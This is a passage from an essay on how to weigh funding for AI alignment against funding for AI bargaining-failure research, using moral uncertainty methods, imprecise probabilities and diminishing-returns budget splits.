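One way to limit this is to cap how good or bad any outcome can be. This works in the example but implies that, beyond some point, more torture hardly matters. Another way is to ignore very small probabilities or be cautious about gambles that depend on them. Baker (2024) argues in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that there is serious reason to doubt that such remedies can be borrowed from ordinary decision theory.

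Another response is to rescale the theories so that none dominates just because its numbers are large. *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), a book by William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, discusses one such method, variance voting, which gives each theory's scores the same spread across the available options. Suppose the options are to solve misalignment, solve bargaining or do nothing. After rescaling, the suffering-focused view needs a credence of 49% to put bargaining first. The version in which conflict is a hundred times worse needs 45%, compared with 0.1% before rescaling.

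However, rescaling discards the information that much more is at stake if the suffering-focused view is right. Baker argues that this kind of rescaling fails to solve the problem of fanaticism. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, raises a separate problem for methods that avoid comparing stakes between theories, including following the theory one finds most plausible. Over a series of choices, these methods can do worse by the standards of every theory the person takes seriously.

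For example, a funder might face two decisions and, in each, follow whichever of views A and B looks more plausible after new arguments come in. Following A instead of B in the first decision gains 1 by A's standards and loses 10 by B's. Following B instead of A in the second gains 1 by B's standards and loses 10 by A's. If the arguments favour A first and B later, the funder ends up 9 worse off by both views' standards than if it had made the opposite choices.

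A parliament could avoid that loss by letting the two views trade. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest acting as an imagined parliament would decide if each theory had delegates in proportion to our credence in it. Delegates with 1% of the seats can't dictate the budget, but they might give up votes on other questions to get some money for preventing executed threats. The result depends on how the delegates bargain, so someone has to choose a bargaining rule, and the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions may again differ.

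Philosophers have not settled on any of these methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* says it is unclear how, if at all, expected utility theory extends to moral uncertainty. A published ranking of the two problems is therefore more useful if it gives the result for each moral view separately, so readers can apply their own credences and method.

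### Are the probabilities too vague to rank anything?

Some critics see an earlier problem in how the probabilities are chosen. Someone may have no good reason to set m at 20% rather than 4% or 40%, and the fact that 20% lies in between isn't a good reason. That person can use imprecise probabilities, which means working with a set of estimates that fit the evidence instead of a single one.

They then need a decision rule. The maximality rule ranks one option above another only if it does better on every estimate in the set. If m could be anywhere between 4% and 40% and everything else stays at the base case, the order reverses at 5%, so the rule ranks neither problem above the other. Andreas Mogensen's *Maximal Cluelessness* argues that this rule is plausible under deep uncertainty and seems to conflict with many of the priority rankings that effective altruists have proposed. "Cluelessness"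 means that the indirect effects of our actions matter enormously and are very hard to foresee.

DiGiovanni goes further, arguing that people can't list all the relevant futures and that the ones they can list are very coarse. "A misaligned future", for example, covers countless different worlds. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample. He concludes that from an impartial standpoint nobody has good reason, on balance, to prefer any action to any other, and this would apply to his own research on safe Pareto improvements.

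In DiGiovanni's worked example, a safety project makes rogue AI systems 2 percentage points less likely to control the future permanently and benevolent humans 1 point more likely to. Nearly all of the remaining point goes to futures worth nothing. The rogue future is worth 0.7. The project adds 0.0058 to the expected value of the future if the benevolent human future is worth 2, but subtracts 0.0122 if it is worth 0.2. DiGiovanni considers both 2 and 0.2 plausible and sees no principled way to weigh them.

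Estimates of this sort change a lot. According to Forethought, MacAskill once estimated that if humanity survives, the future would achieve less than 1% of its potential value, and he now estimates 5–10%.

One objection is that every decision has unknown consequences. People eat sandwiches even though one could kill them in a way they have never imagined. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. Every reasonable way of filling in the details favours eating the sandwich, while reasonable ways of filling in the far future support different choices. Another objection is that unknown effects cancel out on average. He sees no reason to expect them to balance exactly, because learning of one new effect should change what we expect of the others.

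A stronger objection is that under maximality, a single contrary estimate is enough to prevent a ranking. As m rises from 1% to 80% in the base case, the advantage of solving misalignment goes from −0.04 to +0.75. Maximality gives no ranking here, even though about 95% of the range favours solving misalignment. A graded rule could support the conclusion that the evidence mostly favours solving misalignment. But the ends of the range are themselves vague, and they can influence a graded result too much. Adding the suffering-focused case extends the range down to −1.2, and most of it then favours solving bargaining failure.

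Imprecise estimates can still rule some options out. Suppose an alignment project does 100 units of good and a bargaining project does none on one estimate, and the figures are swapped on another. A third project does 1 unit on both estimates. Choosing between the first two projects by coin toss has an expected value of 50 units on both estimates, so it beats the third project even for someone who can't rank alignment against bargaining.

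DiGiovanni's argument applies equally to both problems, and it is a good reason to distrust a comparison that narrowly favours either one. People who accept it can still choose between the problems on other grounds, such as honesty or compassion for those nearby. Even people who reject it need to check whether their ranking holds across the whole range of estimates they find reasonable.

### When to divide effort

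So far we have compared the value of solving each problem completely. A funder with a large budget can fund work on both, and diminishing returns often make that the better choice.

Suppose that each doubling of spending solves the same share of either problem. If X is total spending on alignment and Y is total spending on bargaining, the next dollar does good in proportion to

alignment: gain from solving misalignment ÷ X

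bargaining: gain from solving bargaining ÷ Y

The best split makes these equal, so spending should be proportional to the gains. The small overlap between the gains hardly matters here.

| Case | Share for alignment | Share for bargaining |
|---|---|---|
| Pessimist | 99% | 1% |
| Base case | 78% | 22% |
| Optimist expecting many powers | 32% | 68% |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | 80% |

These are shares of the world's total spending, not of one donor's. If the world already spent $200 million on alignment and $2 million on bargaining (invented figures), the next dollar would do about 29 times as much good on bargaining as on alignment in the base case. Even the pessimist, for whom misalignment is 76 times as large, would slightly prefer to fund bargaining.

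That last result should make us suspicious of the assumption that doubling research is equally productive in both fields. Bargaining researchers can't yet test whether their remedies work in real disputes, and AI assistants may soon do much of the theoretical work. If doubling bargaining research solves only a tenth as large a share of its problem as doubling alignment research does, the next dollar still does about three times as much good in bargaining in the base case. For the pessimist, it does nearly eight times as much good in alignment. So the ratio of the gains isn't enough to choose a grant. How much a doubling achieves in each field could easily matter more than any row of the sensitivity table.

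In the base case, if a doubling is equally productive in both fields, a funder with another $100 million should give about $65 million to bargaining and $35 million to alignment. This would bring spending in the two fields to the 78/22 split. In practice, bargaining has so few researchers that it couldn't use $65 million well for years, and returns would fall much faster than the formula assumes.

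Splitting the budget is a mistake if returns don't diminish. If every dollar solves the same share of a problem, as in the rubbish pile example, the whole budget should go to whichever problem offers more benefit per dollar. The same is true if a project achieves nothing below a minimum size and the budget can pay for only one such project.

A small donor also has little reason to split a donation between the two. Adding $100,000 to the $2 million for bargaining lowers the value of the next dollar there by only about 5%, so if bargaining was clearly the better choice for the first dollar, it still is for the last. Much the same is true for a researcher choosing a career, but skill matters more. Someone who would be ten times as productive in alignment as in bargaining should probably work on alignment, even if the average dollar does five times as much good in bargaining.
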